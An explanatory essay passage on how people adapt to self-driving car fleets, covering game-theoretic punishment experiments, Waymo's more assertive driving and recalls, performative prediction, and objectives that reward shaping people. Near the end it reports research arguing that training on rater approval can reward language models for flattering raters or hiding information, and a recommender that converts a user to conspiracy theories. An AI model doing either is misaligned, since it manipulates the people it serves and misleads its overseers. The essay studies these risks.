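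In the earlier game of chicken, going first is worthwhile for a person if the chance that the car yields is above 40 per cent. If the car actually yields 30 per cent of the time, there is a 15 per cent chance that after ten encounters the person has seen it yield at least five times and wrongly concludes that going first is better. After 100 encounters, the chance of this mistake is about 1 per cent. That many encounters might take years with a single car but only a few weeks with a fleet, provided that people recognise the cars and know that they all behave alike.

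The operator learns from the same encounters, and from its cars' encounters with everyone else. Waymo (2023) says its software updates work "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that flags poor driving across the fleet and generates better alternatives, which become training data. Waymo tests the retrained policy in simulation before putting it on the road. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the fleet drives millions of miles a week.

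If each of an operator's 4,000 cars had ten disputes over space a day, the operator would record 40,000 disputes daily. A commuter who had five a day would need about 22 years to have as many. But the commuter can adapt by the next morning, while the operator has to retrain and test its driving policy first.

Waymo says it checks for safety, obeying traffic law and smooth driving, and doesn't mention trying to keep people yielding. Retraining could still push a fleet towards this without anyone intending it. If the software that reviews encounters scores successful merges as good driving and failed ones as poor, retraining will favour whatever still makes people give way. Each new version would then adapt to people who had already adapted to the last one.

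An operator that owns the whole fleet also has a reason to care about what people learn. A human driver who refuses to let a stranger push in loses time and will probably never meet that stranger again. When a self-driving car refuses, the next car in the fleet that the person meets benefits, so the operator can gain by losing time in one encounter to change how people behave in thousands of others.

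Game theorists call this building a reputation. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves that, in a certain class of games, a patient player who meets a long series of short-lived opponents can take one action every time and secure roughly the payoff of being committed to it. This holds even if the opponents remember only the most recent encounters. In chicken, a player benefits from a reputation for going. The theorem may not cover traffic, and a car can't build that reputation by hitting people, so an operator would need some other way to discourage those who push in.

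The cars' reputation can also become outdated. An update may change when they yield without changing how they look, so a pedestrian who steps out because the old version always stopped could misjudge the new one.

Sagheb and colleagues tested only one car with one person at a time. Planning for a town of people who learn is much harder, because each additional person adds another hidden strategy and another set of rules for the car to estimate. A fleet could instead track how people respond on average, but it might misjudge both the commuter who meets its cars every day and the visitor who has never seen one. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), few traffic models include how people and self-driving cars adapt to each other, and no large dataset yet tracks those changes over time.

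## Can a car resist being pushed around without becoming a bully?

A self-driving car that always gives way will lose its turn to anyone who notices, and it can't deter them by hitting them. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested a car that gave way to people who took its turn, then deliberately delayed them at the next encounter. Most of the people it delayed stopped taking its turn within a few rounds.

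### Eighteen seconds on a bridge

Fifty-five people in the United States played an online game in which they drove towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other side. Either car could move forward, stay put or back up. One car always started noticeably closer to the bridge and had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds, starting closer in half of them, and earned 13 cents a round minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

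Eighteen participants faced a cautious car that waited when it started further away. When it started closer, it set off across the bridge but backed up if the person drove on too. The researchers counted a round as bullying if the person took the car's turn by forcing it back and finishing first, or blocked it until the 26-second limit ran out.

The other 37 faced a car that drove the same way until someone bullied it. In the next round it drove onto the bridge and dawdled there, holding the person up for 18 seconds. It went back to normal once the person respected the right of way.

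| | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied the car at least once | 16 of 18 | 31 of 37 |
| Of those, bullied it again | 16 of 16 | 17 of 31 |
| Described their own driving as fair | 32% | 73% |
| Described the car's driving as fair | 91% | 85% |

The difference in repeat bullying is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). With the cautious car, people generally took a few rounds to discover that it would back up, and then made it do so at every opportunity, even though most of them didn't consider their own driving fair. This is also some of the clearest evidence that people learn to exploit a car that always yields, although they stood to gain only a few cents and risked no crash.

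Punishment didn't stop everyone at once, and more than half of the people who experienced it bullied the car again. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the delay, because the punishing car honked while being bullied and throughout the next round. Some people may have stopped because of the noise or the embarrassment. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this but point to survey answers that mention the delay, including one participant's comment that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round". A third group that heard the horn but never had to wait would have separated the effect of the horn from that of the delay.

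### The car's best strategy was to bully

To choose the punishment, the researchers treated each round as a leader-follower game, with $c$ as the car's strategy and $h^*(c)$ as the person's best response. They looked for the strategy that pays the car most while holding the person's payoff to a cap, $\theta$:

$$\max_c \; V_{\text{car}}\big(c, h^*(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{person}}\big(c, h^*(c)\big) \le \theta$$

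The cap ensures that the punishment harms its target, and the maximisation keeps the car's own losses no greater than necessary. The harshest punishment available was to block the bridge indefinitely, which would have stranded the car too.

The software solves a simplified version of the game by working backwards from the end of a round. For each position, it keeps a set of payoff pairs the car could bring about, including averages from choosing between moves at random. It then picks the pair that is best for the car among those that give the person at most $\theta$.

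Even with four positions for each car and ten moves each, the game tree has 2.6 million nodes. The method also relies on the players taking turns. If they act at the same time, as drivers do, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known general method stays fast as the problem grows.

In the simplified game, a person earned about 12 cents by going first and 10 cents by waiting for the car to cross at full speed, so bullying gained them 2 cents. The next round would normally be worth 11 cents on average, because the person had the right of way half the time. A punishment that caps that round at $\theta$ cents therefore costs $11 - \theta$, and bullying stops paying when

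$$11 - \theta > 2, \quad \text{that is, when } \theta < 9.$$

The researchers set $\theta$ at 2 cents, so people lost about 9 cents for every 2 they gained. By this arithmetic, a delay of a few seconds would have been enough, though people might not have noticed it or connected it to what they had done.

Without a cap on the person's earnings, the car's best strategy was to take the bridge first every time, whoever had the right of way. A higher cap wouldn't have made the car yield more often, although the paper associates yielding with caps of 12 cents or more. Going first leaves the person with 10 cents, which is within any cap of 10 cents or more, and earns the car more than yielding does.

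The car let people have their turn only because the researchers had hand-coded the right-of-way rule into its normal mode. Without that rule, a car designed to maximise its own payoff would have been a bully. Adding a courtesy term to the planner, as Sun and colleagues did, is another way to prevent this.

The punishing mode also ignored the right of way. After someone bullied the car, it blocked the bridge in the next round even if the person had priority, which was probably the case about half the time. A fairer car would refuse to yield only when it had priority. It could do this safely on the bridge by stopping and not backing up, so the person would gain nothing by driving on. The researchers didn't test this version.

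### Punishing someone who has already gone

On a real road, a self-driving car rarely meets the same person twice. By the time it could retaliate against a driver who cut in, that driver is gone, and the next one has done nothing wrong. A fleet could recognise number plates and have another of its cars drive slowly in front of the same driver a week later, but few people would connect the delay with what they had done. The fleet would also have to track where people drive.

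Dawdling also delays other people. On the bridge, the self-driving car was empty and nobody was waiting behind it, but in traffic an 18-second delay would hold up the car's passengers and every driver in the queue.

Speed makes an even bigger difference. Two cars that meet nose to nose at walking pace can both stop and wait. But when someone pulls out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car has to brake, which lets the other driver go first. The car can resist only before this happens, by holding its speed while the other driver is still deciding. If the driver pulls out anyway, the car has to brake harder.

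### A car that responds to the other driver

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car that decides whether to go while the encounter is still unfolding. Fifty drivers from New York City wore virtual-reality headsets and drove through 12 junctions with yield signs on both roads. A self-driving car matched their speed so that the two would arrive together, and then did one of three things:

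- **Responsive:** a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers decided whether to go. If it judged that the car shouldn't cross yet, the car kept slowing down and the network kept reconsidering.
- **Always yielding:** the car slowed down and rolled towards the junction at a low, steady speed, whatever the driver did.
- **Never yielding:** the car drove straight through.

Participants rated each encounter on five-point scales. They found the responsive car 0.49 points less stressful than the yielding one and 0.78 points less stressful than the never-yielding one. The yielding car made them about 0.4 points more hesitant than either of the others did. Some found the never-yielding car easy to deal with because its intentions were clear, but 20 of the 50 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless.

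The yielding car may have done badly because it kept rolling instead of stopping, which made its yielding unclear. One participant described it as "pushy aggressive", like drivers who inch forward to hurry others along. A car that stopped early and clearly might have scored much better. Another participant, who had encountered Waymo's cars in San Francisco, recalled stand-offs of up to 30 seconds in which both sides waited.

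Yang and colleagues recorded how people drove but analysed only how they felt, so the study doesn't show whether anyone took advantage of the yielding car. Participants also had little chance to learn to do so, because they met each version of the car only four times, in random order, and all three versions looked the same.

Responding to other drivers may not protect a car from being exploited, either. People often wait for a pushy driver and go ahead of a hesitant one. A network that copies human drivers could learn to do the same, and drivers would soon find that pushing works.

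A car that insists on its legal right of way may also meet people who don't know the rule. When two cars reach this kind of junction at the same time, American drivers should yield to the car on the right. Only 4 of the 50 participants mentioned this when explaining how they decide whether to yield. Nearly all said it mattered who arrived first, and a majority believed it depended on which way each car was turning. Many would think a car that followed the rule was taking their turn.

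### Waymo's cars become less polite

Waymo's cars used to be known for their deference. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that if one reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, it would wait. By late 2025, people in San Francisco were noticing that the cars had become less deferential.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He also said the cars have to make trade-offs when rules conflict. For example, they will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. He didn't give people taking the cars' turn as a reason for the change,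 but a more assertive car would help with that too.

Some reported behaviour went further. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for making a U-turn under a sign that banned it. At a four-way stop, another car set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. One resident had heard from a friend about a car that rolled through a stop sign, but Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely. Another car startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

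Of these, only the four-way stop looks much like exploitation, and only if another driver had to wait as a result. An illegal U-turn on an empty road takes nobody's right of way. The pedestrian had already crossed in front of the car, so it didn't take his either, though it left him a smaller margin than the older software would have.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of millions of rides. A count of complaints can't show whether the cars yield less often than human drivers do. At one site in Oslo, drivers failed to give way in nearly a third of encounters with people at pedestrian crossings, and probably nobody complained about most of those failures.

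### What regulators acted on

When the San Bruno police stopped the car, California law gave them no way to cite a vehicle without a driver. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that now let police send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The department can also restrict how many cars a company may run and where, how fast and in what weather they may drive.

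In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after events that Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three of Waymo's cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too.

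*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and for now Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The other was for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and Waymo was still working on a fix.

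An earlier recall, in December 2025, concerned cars that illegally passed stopped school buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed its recent software updates were enough. A month later, one of its cars in Austin passed a bus that was picking up children.

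That case shows that inferring a driving style from one incident can be misleading. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

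All of these are failures to yield, and some were dangerous. But nothing in the accounts suggests that the cars went because they predicted someone else would brake. The regulators were responding mainly to cars that misread closed lanes, police and school buses. None of their actions was about cars pushing in at junctions or squeezing into gaps, which is harder to prove and seldom ends in a crash.

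### Why crash rates don't show who gives way

In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. They had 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 4 per cent more, though the sample was small.

The researchers left out minor crashes because companies report almost every scrape, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

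Those miles date from 2021 to 2024, before the change in style that people noticed in 2025. The study is good evidence that the older, more deferential software was safe, but it can't show whether the assertive version is. Waymo's own figures, mostly from miles driven after the IIHS study period, still show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, so the new style hasn't obviously made the cars dangerous. But figures that pool several years could hide a smaller change. Sellers argues in *Robotaxi hooligans* that insurers will need incident rates for each software version, because an update can change the risk mid-policy.

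Even a perfect crash rate for the current software wouldn't show whether the cars take other people's turns. Suppose they did so once every 100 miles, and the other person failed to brake in time in one case out of 100,000. Over 50 million miles, the cars would take someone else's turn 500,000 times. In nearly every case, the other person would brake for a car that had no right to go, and only five extra crashes would result. Adding those to the 64 that IIHS counted would reduce the cars' advantage over human drivers by less than three percentage points.

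Crash rates show just as little about people who cut in front of the cars, but braking records would show more. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking by their cars, which should give some idea of how often people force the cars to stop. The reports won't show how often the cars make other drivers brake hard, but Waymo's cars could often measure that, since their sensors track the vehicles around them.

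### Refusing now and then

A car could also discourage people by occasionally refusing to yield, so that they can't be sure it will stop. How often it has to refuse depends on how bad the outcome is for someone who guesses wrong. With the original payoffs in the game of chicken, the car would have to refuse at least 60 per cent of the time to deter anyone. If the penalty for a crash were 1,000 points, refusing about 3 per cent of the time would be enough.

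Rare refusals to yield therefore work only if they are dangerous. Soni and Fox describe a milder penalty, in which the car comes uncomfortably close to people, but this would have to happen so often that people could predict it. Mun and colleagues also found that drivers distrusted a car that kept them unsure.

The bridge experiment suggests making the car easier to understand. The car punished people according to a simple rule, and they changed their behaviour once they worked it out. The researchers noticed informally that without the horn, participants didn't understand why the car behaved as it did. Random refusals give people even less to learn from, because they happen whether or not anyone has done anything wrong.

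A car can still vary its yielding somewhat without causing harm. It can sometimes refuse to make space for a driver who wants to join its lane, as long as both cars have plenty of room to slow down. But it must yield to someone already in its path, so a driver bold enough to move in first will still get through.

### Hiding the car

If people exploit self-driving cars because they recognise them, a company could try to make the cars look ordinary. This might reduce exploitation of a timid car, but it could increase exploitation of an assertive one, because people who can't recognise the car can't learn that it doesn't yield easily.

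Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles*, used a driving simulator to study how these two factors affected drivers looking for a gap in main-road traffic at a junction. Drivers accepted larger gaps, and had larger critical gaps, when the self-driving cars were recognisable and drove aggressively. When merging in front of recognisable cars, they also had larger critical gaps in aggressive traffic than in defensive traffic. This suggests that the effect of a visible roof sensor depends on how the cars that carry it usually drive, though drivers in a simulator did not risk injury if they misjudged a gap.

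Waymo's move towards assertive driving may therefore be discouraging people from cutting in partly because its cars are so easy to spot.

Disguising self-driving cars causes other problems. Police officers and firefighters need to know when a car has no driver so they can use the override systems and company phone line that California's rules give them. A pedestrian who looks for a driver's face before crossing also needs to know that the car may not have a driver.

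### Ticketing the person who cuts in

Fines could deter exploitation without any change in how the car drives. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled pedestrians who take advantage of cautious cars and suggested that cities might need new traffic rules. Cutting in to take someone's turn usually breaks existing rules, though, and the difficulty has been catching people who do it.

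Self-driving cars make that much easier because they record their surroundings. A driver who saves 10 seconds by cutting in, and who values time at $20 an hour, gains about 6 cents. A $200 fine would cancel out that gain if it were imposed about once in every 3,600 cut-ins. A fleet that passed its recordings to the police could easily get drivers fined that often.

Real drivers are unlikely to work this out. Someone who cut in once a day and was fined once every ten years might never connect the two, just as a very short delay on the bridge might have gone unnoticed. People would probably learn faster from smaller, more frequent fines.

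A fine, unlike dawdling by the car, penalizes only the person who broke the rule, and that person can contest it in court. But the evidence would come from a company that profits when others give way to its cars. For the system to be fair, the company would also have to hand over recordings of its own violations. The cameras would also record everyone else on the street.

Fines still wouldn't affect people who benefit from a car's caution without breaking any rule, such as most pedestrians at a crosswalk. A company that wanted those people to wait would have to make its cars more intimidating than the law allows.

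## What goes wrong when an objective assumes that people will not change?

Many driving policies, timid or assertive, rely on a forecast of what people will do. Engineers usually base that forecast on recordings of people who had rarely encountered a self-driving car. Once people become familiar with the cars, they may stop behaving as they did in the recordings.

Let $\pi$ be a driving policy and $h$ be people's behaviour, meaning the rule that links what the car does to what people do in response. $J(\pi, h)$ is the average score that the policy earns on its objective when people behave as $h$. Engineers have recordings of people's earlier behaviour, $h_0$, and look for the policy that scores best against it:

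$$\pi_0 = \arg\max_\pi \; J(\pi, h_0)$$

After the car has been on the road for a while, people behave as $h(\pi_0)$, so the policy scores $J(\pi_0, h(\pi_0))$. To get the best result after people adapt, engineers would have to maximise $J(\pi, h(\pi))$, in which changing the policy also changes how people behave.

A planner that predicts people's reactions, such as the leader-follower planner, can still make this mistake if it assumes that the rule behind those reactions never changes.

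### Going promises 90 and delivers 30

In the payoff table used earlier for the game of chicken, a car that goes scores 100 points if the person yields and 0 if the person goes. A car that yields scores 70 if the person also yields and 20 if the person goes. If people yielded in 90 per cent of the recorded encounters, the expected score is 0.9 × 100 = 90 points for going and 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 points for yielding. Training therefore produces a policy that goes every time.

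People who keep losing their place to the car learn to go first, as drivers did in the repeated-encounter experiments. Suppose they now yield only 30 per cent of the time.

| | People yield 90% of the time (recorded) | People yield 30% of the time (adapted) |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 90 | 30 |
| Car yields | 65 | 35 |

The car earns 60 points less than its makers expected. Yielding would have earned 35 points, only 5 more than the car got. The other 55 points of the shortfall depended on people being willing to yield, so no action by the car can recover them in the next encounter. An engineer who looks only for a better action can therefore gain just 5 points, although the policy has lost most of its expected score.

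A simulator built from the same recordings won't reveal the problem, because its simulated people yield 90 per cent of the time no matter how often the car goes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye (2017), makes a similar point about crashes. Suppose engineers confirm that a simulator reproduces one driving policy's real crash rate almost exactly, then switch to a policy that, once in 100 million times, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include that confusion, so its accuracy for the old policy doesn't guarantee accuracy for the new one.

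### Stable under retraining, or best

When people change their behavior, the obvious response is to collect new data and retrain the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, work out when retraining succeeds. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a model that loses its accuracy because drivers act on its predictions.

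Let $\theta$ be the model's settings, $\ell(Z; \theta)$ its error on a data point $Z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that people produce once the model is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)} \; \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Retraining finds the model with the smallest error on the data that the previous model brought about:

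$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)} \; \ell(Z; \theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable driving policy is the best response to people as they behave under that policy, while an optimal one maximises $J(\pi, h(\pi))$. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a policy trained by reinforcement learning also affects the situations it will be used in, which is why the framework applies to driving.

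Their example of the difference is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50 per cent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 62.5 per cent, which matches the coin's actual chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 66.7 per cent, although the chance of heads is then only 63.3 per cent. Exaggerating reduces the average squared error because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

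The effect of retraining depends on how people treat a car that yields. In the new recordings, people yield 30 per cent of the time, so the retrained policy yields and should earn 35 points. Suppose that people then take advantage of the car, as most participants did with the cautious car on the one-lane bridge, and yield only 10 per cent of the time. The car now earns 25 points. Going would earn only 10 among these people, so retraining again would leave the policy unchanged, which makes it stable. But the car earned 30 points when it always went, so it does worse under the stable policy.

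Suppose instead that people relax when the car stops pushing in, and go back to yielding 90 per cent of the time. Yielding now earns the car 65 points, but going looks worth 90 based on the new recordings, so the next version goes. People then stop yielding, so the version after that yields, and the policy alternates for ever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that follows the same pattern.

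Even a policy that escapes this cycle can settle on a poor mix of going and yielding. If people's yielding falls steadily from 90 per cent when the car always yields to 30 per cent when it always goes, they will yield 40 per cent of the time to a car that goes five times in six. Going and yielding then both earn 40 points, so engineers will see no reason in the new data to change the mix. A car that always yielded would earn 65. A company could therefore retrain until its policy stopped changing and still be far from the best result.

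Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if the error is smooth, curves upwards strongly enough, and people don't react too much to the model. Let $\beta$ limit how quickly the error's gradient can change, $\gamma$ measure the curvature, and $\varepsilon$ limit how far the data move when the model's settings move by one unit. Retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. The stable model is also close to the optimal one if the curvature is strong and the error doesn't change too quickly with the data.

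A simulation based on 18,357 real credit records tested retraining when borrowers changed their finances to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly but failed to converge when they reacted strongly. Convergence is not guaranteed in the game of chicken, because the car's expected score is a straight-line function of how often it goes and people react strongly.

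*Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that people in the basic framework also react to each model as if it were the first one deployed, although a variation lets them remember earlier ones. Real drivers may still distrust a considerate new version because of what the old one did. They can also change while the software stays the same, as they did over 36 encounters with the leader-follower car.

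### Braking misread as willingness

Some planners infer what drivers want from how they drive. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) uses social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a driver gives to other people's rewards. It gives the example of a motorway driver who slows down to let a car merge from the ramp.

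A driver who brakes because a car has just cut in 5 metres ahead has shown only a preference for not crashing. Software that treats this the same as yielding by choice will misclassify forced braking as generosity.

Suppose that half of drivers are considerate and half are competitive. When they have a real choice, considerate drivers brake for a merging car 80 per cent of the time and competitive drivers 20 per cent. When the car cuts in close, everyone brakes. If the software applies those percentages to close cut-ins, its estimate of the probability that a driver is considerate rises from 50 to 80 per cent after the driver brakes once, and to 99.9 per cent after five times. The correct probability is still 50 per cent, because a competitive driver would also have braked every time. A planner that prefers to cut in on considerate drivers would then cut in on this driver again, and the resulting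 braking would seem to confirm the estimate.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses errors about which options a person had. In its example, a person can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages, and a robot that doesn't realise this concludes that the person values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. A planner could make the same mistake about a driver who brakes because a lorry is stopping them from changing lanes. If it assumed that the next lane was free, it would conclude that the driver preferred braking to changing lanes.

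The paper also finds that some of these errors do more harm than others, so designers may be able to favor the less harmful ones. In traffic, that would probably mean treating braking as forced unless the driver clearly had another option.

Researchers disagree about how much a wrong model of people matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that in simulations, including one of driving, modeling people's irrationality incorrectly did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors in the model can cause arbitrarily large mistakes about what people want if an adversary chooses the errors. But they also show that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the mistake grows at most in proportion to the model's error.

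If drivers adapt, the errors could become systematic. Drivers who most dislike being cut off have the strongest reason to change lanes before the self-driving car reaches them. Later recordings of cut-ins would then show mostly drivers who still brake, which would strengthen the impression that people don't mind being cut off.

### An objective that rewards shaping people

Engineers can keep the forecast up to date by modelling how people learn, as Sagheb's group did with its dynamic human model. But a car that plans with such a model can also gain by changing what people learn. In $J(\pi, h(\pi))$, a policy can score higher by driving better or by making people more willing to give way. In the payoff example, a car that always goes would gain 60 points per encounter by getting people to yield 90 per cent of the time again.

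*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general form of this problem. In its model, an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function. This function describes how the person judges outcomes, and it can depend on their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge the system's actions.

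In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob dislikes the first one, so showing it scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time and plans at least three steps ahead, it will convert him. If it always uses his initial preferences, it won't. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers measured his preferences, a system that always uses those preferences will try to keep him one even if he changes his mind.

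Most driving objectives don't include the other driver's satisfaction, but the courtesy term that Sun and colleagues added does, because it penalizes the car for part of the burden on the driver. Suppose being cut off is a burden of 10 points the first time and 3 points each time after that, because the driver gets used to it. The courtesy term penalizes the car by the same amounts, while merging behind the driver carries a penalty of 4 points each time. For a single merge, the car waits. Over eight merges with the same driver, the penalties total 32 points for waiting and 31 for cutting in, so a car that plans that far ahead cuts in from the start.

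The planner that Sun and colleagues built couldn't do this, because it looked only one second ahead. But short planning horizons don't remove every incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A recommender with a short horizon will show clickbait that one with a longer horizon would avoid. The leader-follower car also had a short horizon, but planning further ahead only made the later version better at holding drivers back.

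Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ones that judge the system by the person's initial, current or final preferences. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. That standard is especially hard to apply in traffic, because a car that approaches a crosswalk at 50 km/h and does nothing new keeps moving, which pressures a pedestrian to wait.

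The same analysis covers chatbots. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of finished answers, and Carroll and colleagues argue that this can reward a model for winning raters over by flattering them or hiding information. The comparison with driving is limited because a driver who has learned to close the gap is resisting the car, while Bob no longer wants to resist. Sagheb and colleagues object that this framework still assumes people always change by the same rules.

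### Courtesy compared with what?

Engineers could change the objective, constrain the policy or change how they test it. None of these repairs deals with all three failures.

| Repair | Forecast goes out of date | Forced braking looks like willingness | Car gains by shaping people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the car for inconveniencing others | Not fixed | Not fixed | Reduced, unless people get used to it |
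| Penalise changes in people's behaviour | Not fixed | Not fixed | Reduced within an encounter |
| Keep the policy close to recorded human driving | Partly fixed | Avoided if it infers no preferences | Reduced |
| Forbid the car to take another person's turn | Matters less | Matters less | Limited to the car's own turn |
| Test with people who know the car | Detected | Not fixed | Possibly made worse |

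Sun and colleagues penalise the car for leaving a driver worse off than in an alternative, but they calculate both outcomes from the situation at the moment of planning, which people may already have changed. In the earlier example, a driver at 20 m/s had to brake at 2.5 m/s² when a car doing 15 m/s merged 5 metres ahead. A driver who knows these cars may slow to 15 m/s beforehand. The car can then merge at the same distance without making the driver brake, so much of the penalty disappears, even though the driver had to slow down for the car before the calculation began.

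Engineers could instead use the same driver's behaviour around human-driven cars as the baseline. That comparison would include the early slowing, at least until the driver started slowing early for human drivers too.

The weight that a car's objective gives to courtesy also affects what people learn. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers could make the car more courteous than human drivers, particularly when it has no passengers. This would protect other drivers, but people might learn that empty cars are the best ones to cut in front of.

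Another approach is to penalise the car for changing what other drivers do. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) gives the car a courtesy reward of $e^{-D}$, where $D$ measures the difference between the other driver's likely actions without the car and with it. If a driver would brake 10 per cent of the time without the car and 20 per cent with it, the reward is 0.96. If the driver would brake 90 per cent of the time with the car, the reward falls to 0.17. But both forecasts come from a model of the driver's preferences, so the reward will be inaccurate if that model is out of date.

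This kind of penalty also treats helpful changes as harmful. Pedestrians who trust self-driving cars to stop may start using a right of way they used to give up, but a car penalised for changing their behaviour would have to keep them too afraid to use it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a careful car may sometimes affect others, because one that changed lanes only when others could continue undisturbed would be too cautious for most societies and would block traffic.

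### Recorded drivers and right-of-way rules

The recorded driving that Cornelisse and colleagues used as an anchor can discourage a car from pushing in, but it does much less to protect the car from people who learn to take its turn. If people do learn this, the anchor will keep pulling the policy towards the habits of the recorded drivers, whom nobody was trying to exploit.

The anchor needs only 30 minutes of driving data. Sixty times as much data didn't clearly reduce at-fault collisions further, and the policy's score for realistic driving stopped improving after 30 minutes of data. Engineers could therefore record a new anchor every few months, but by then the drivers they record might have learned habits from the cars. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes how drivers tend to act like the drivers around them, so those habits could spread even to people who seldom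 meet a self-driving car. Replacing the anchor would then be another form of retraining, with no guarantee that it would converge.

A right-of-way rule can stop a car from taking someone's turn even if the car predicts that the person will certainly brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include such a rule, "Right-of-way is given, not taken," in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that also forbids reckless cutting in. If the car may go only when it has priority, a drop in how often people yield, from 90 to 30 per cent, no longer affects whether it goes out of turn.

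It is hard to define who has right of way. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) argues that RSS doesn't explain what right of way is or when it passes from one vehicle to another. It adds that when there is no clearer rule and no threat of danger, most drivers yield to whoever can occupy the space faster and more easily. A self-driving car that followed this custom could claim any gap it reached first, but a human driver could also speed up to take the gap before it.

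Rules that bind only the car also can't stop people from going when it is the car's turn. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), each RSS rule guarantees that the car behaves responsibly, but the proof that the car is safe assumes that other vehicles behave responsibly too. Drivers who learn to cut recklessly in front of the car break that assumption.

### Testing with people who have learned

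Engineers can estimate $J(\pi, h(\pi))$ directly by letting people meet the car many times and scoring only the later encounters. In the payoff example, they would find that the policy earns 30 points instead of 90. If people yield 30 per cent of the time, a test would need about 180 independent encounters to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate is below the break-even point of 40 per cent. Repeated encounters with the same person aren't independent, so the test couldn't rely on just a few people.

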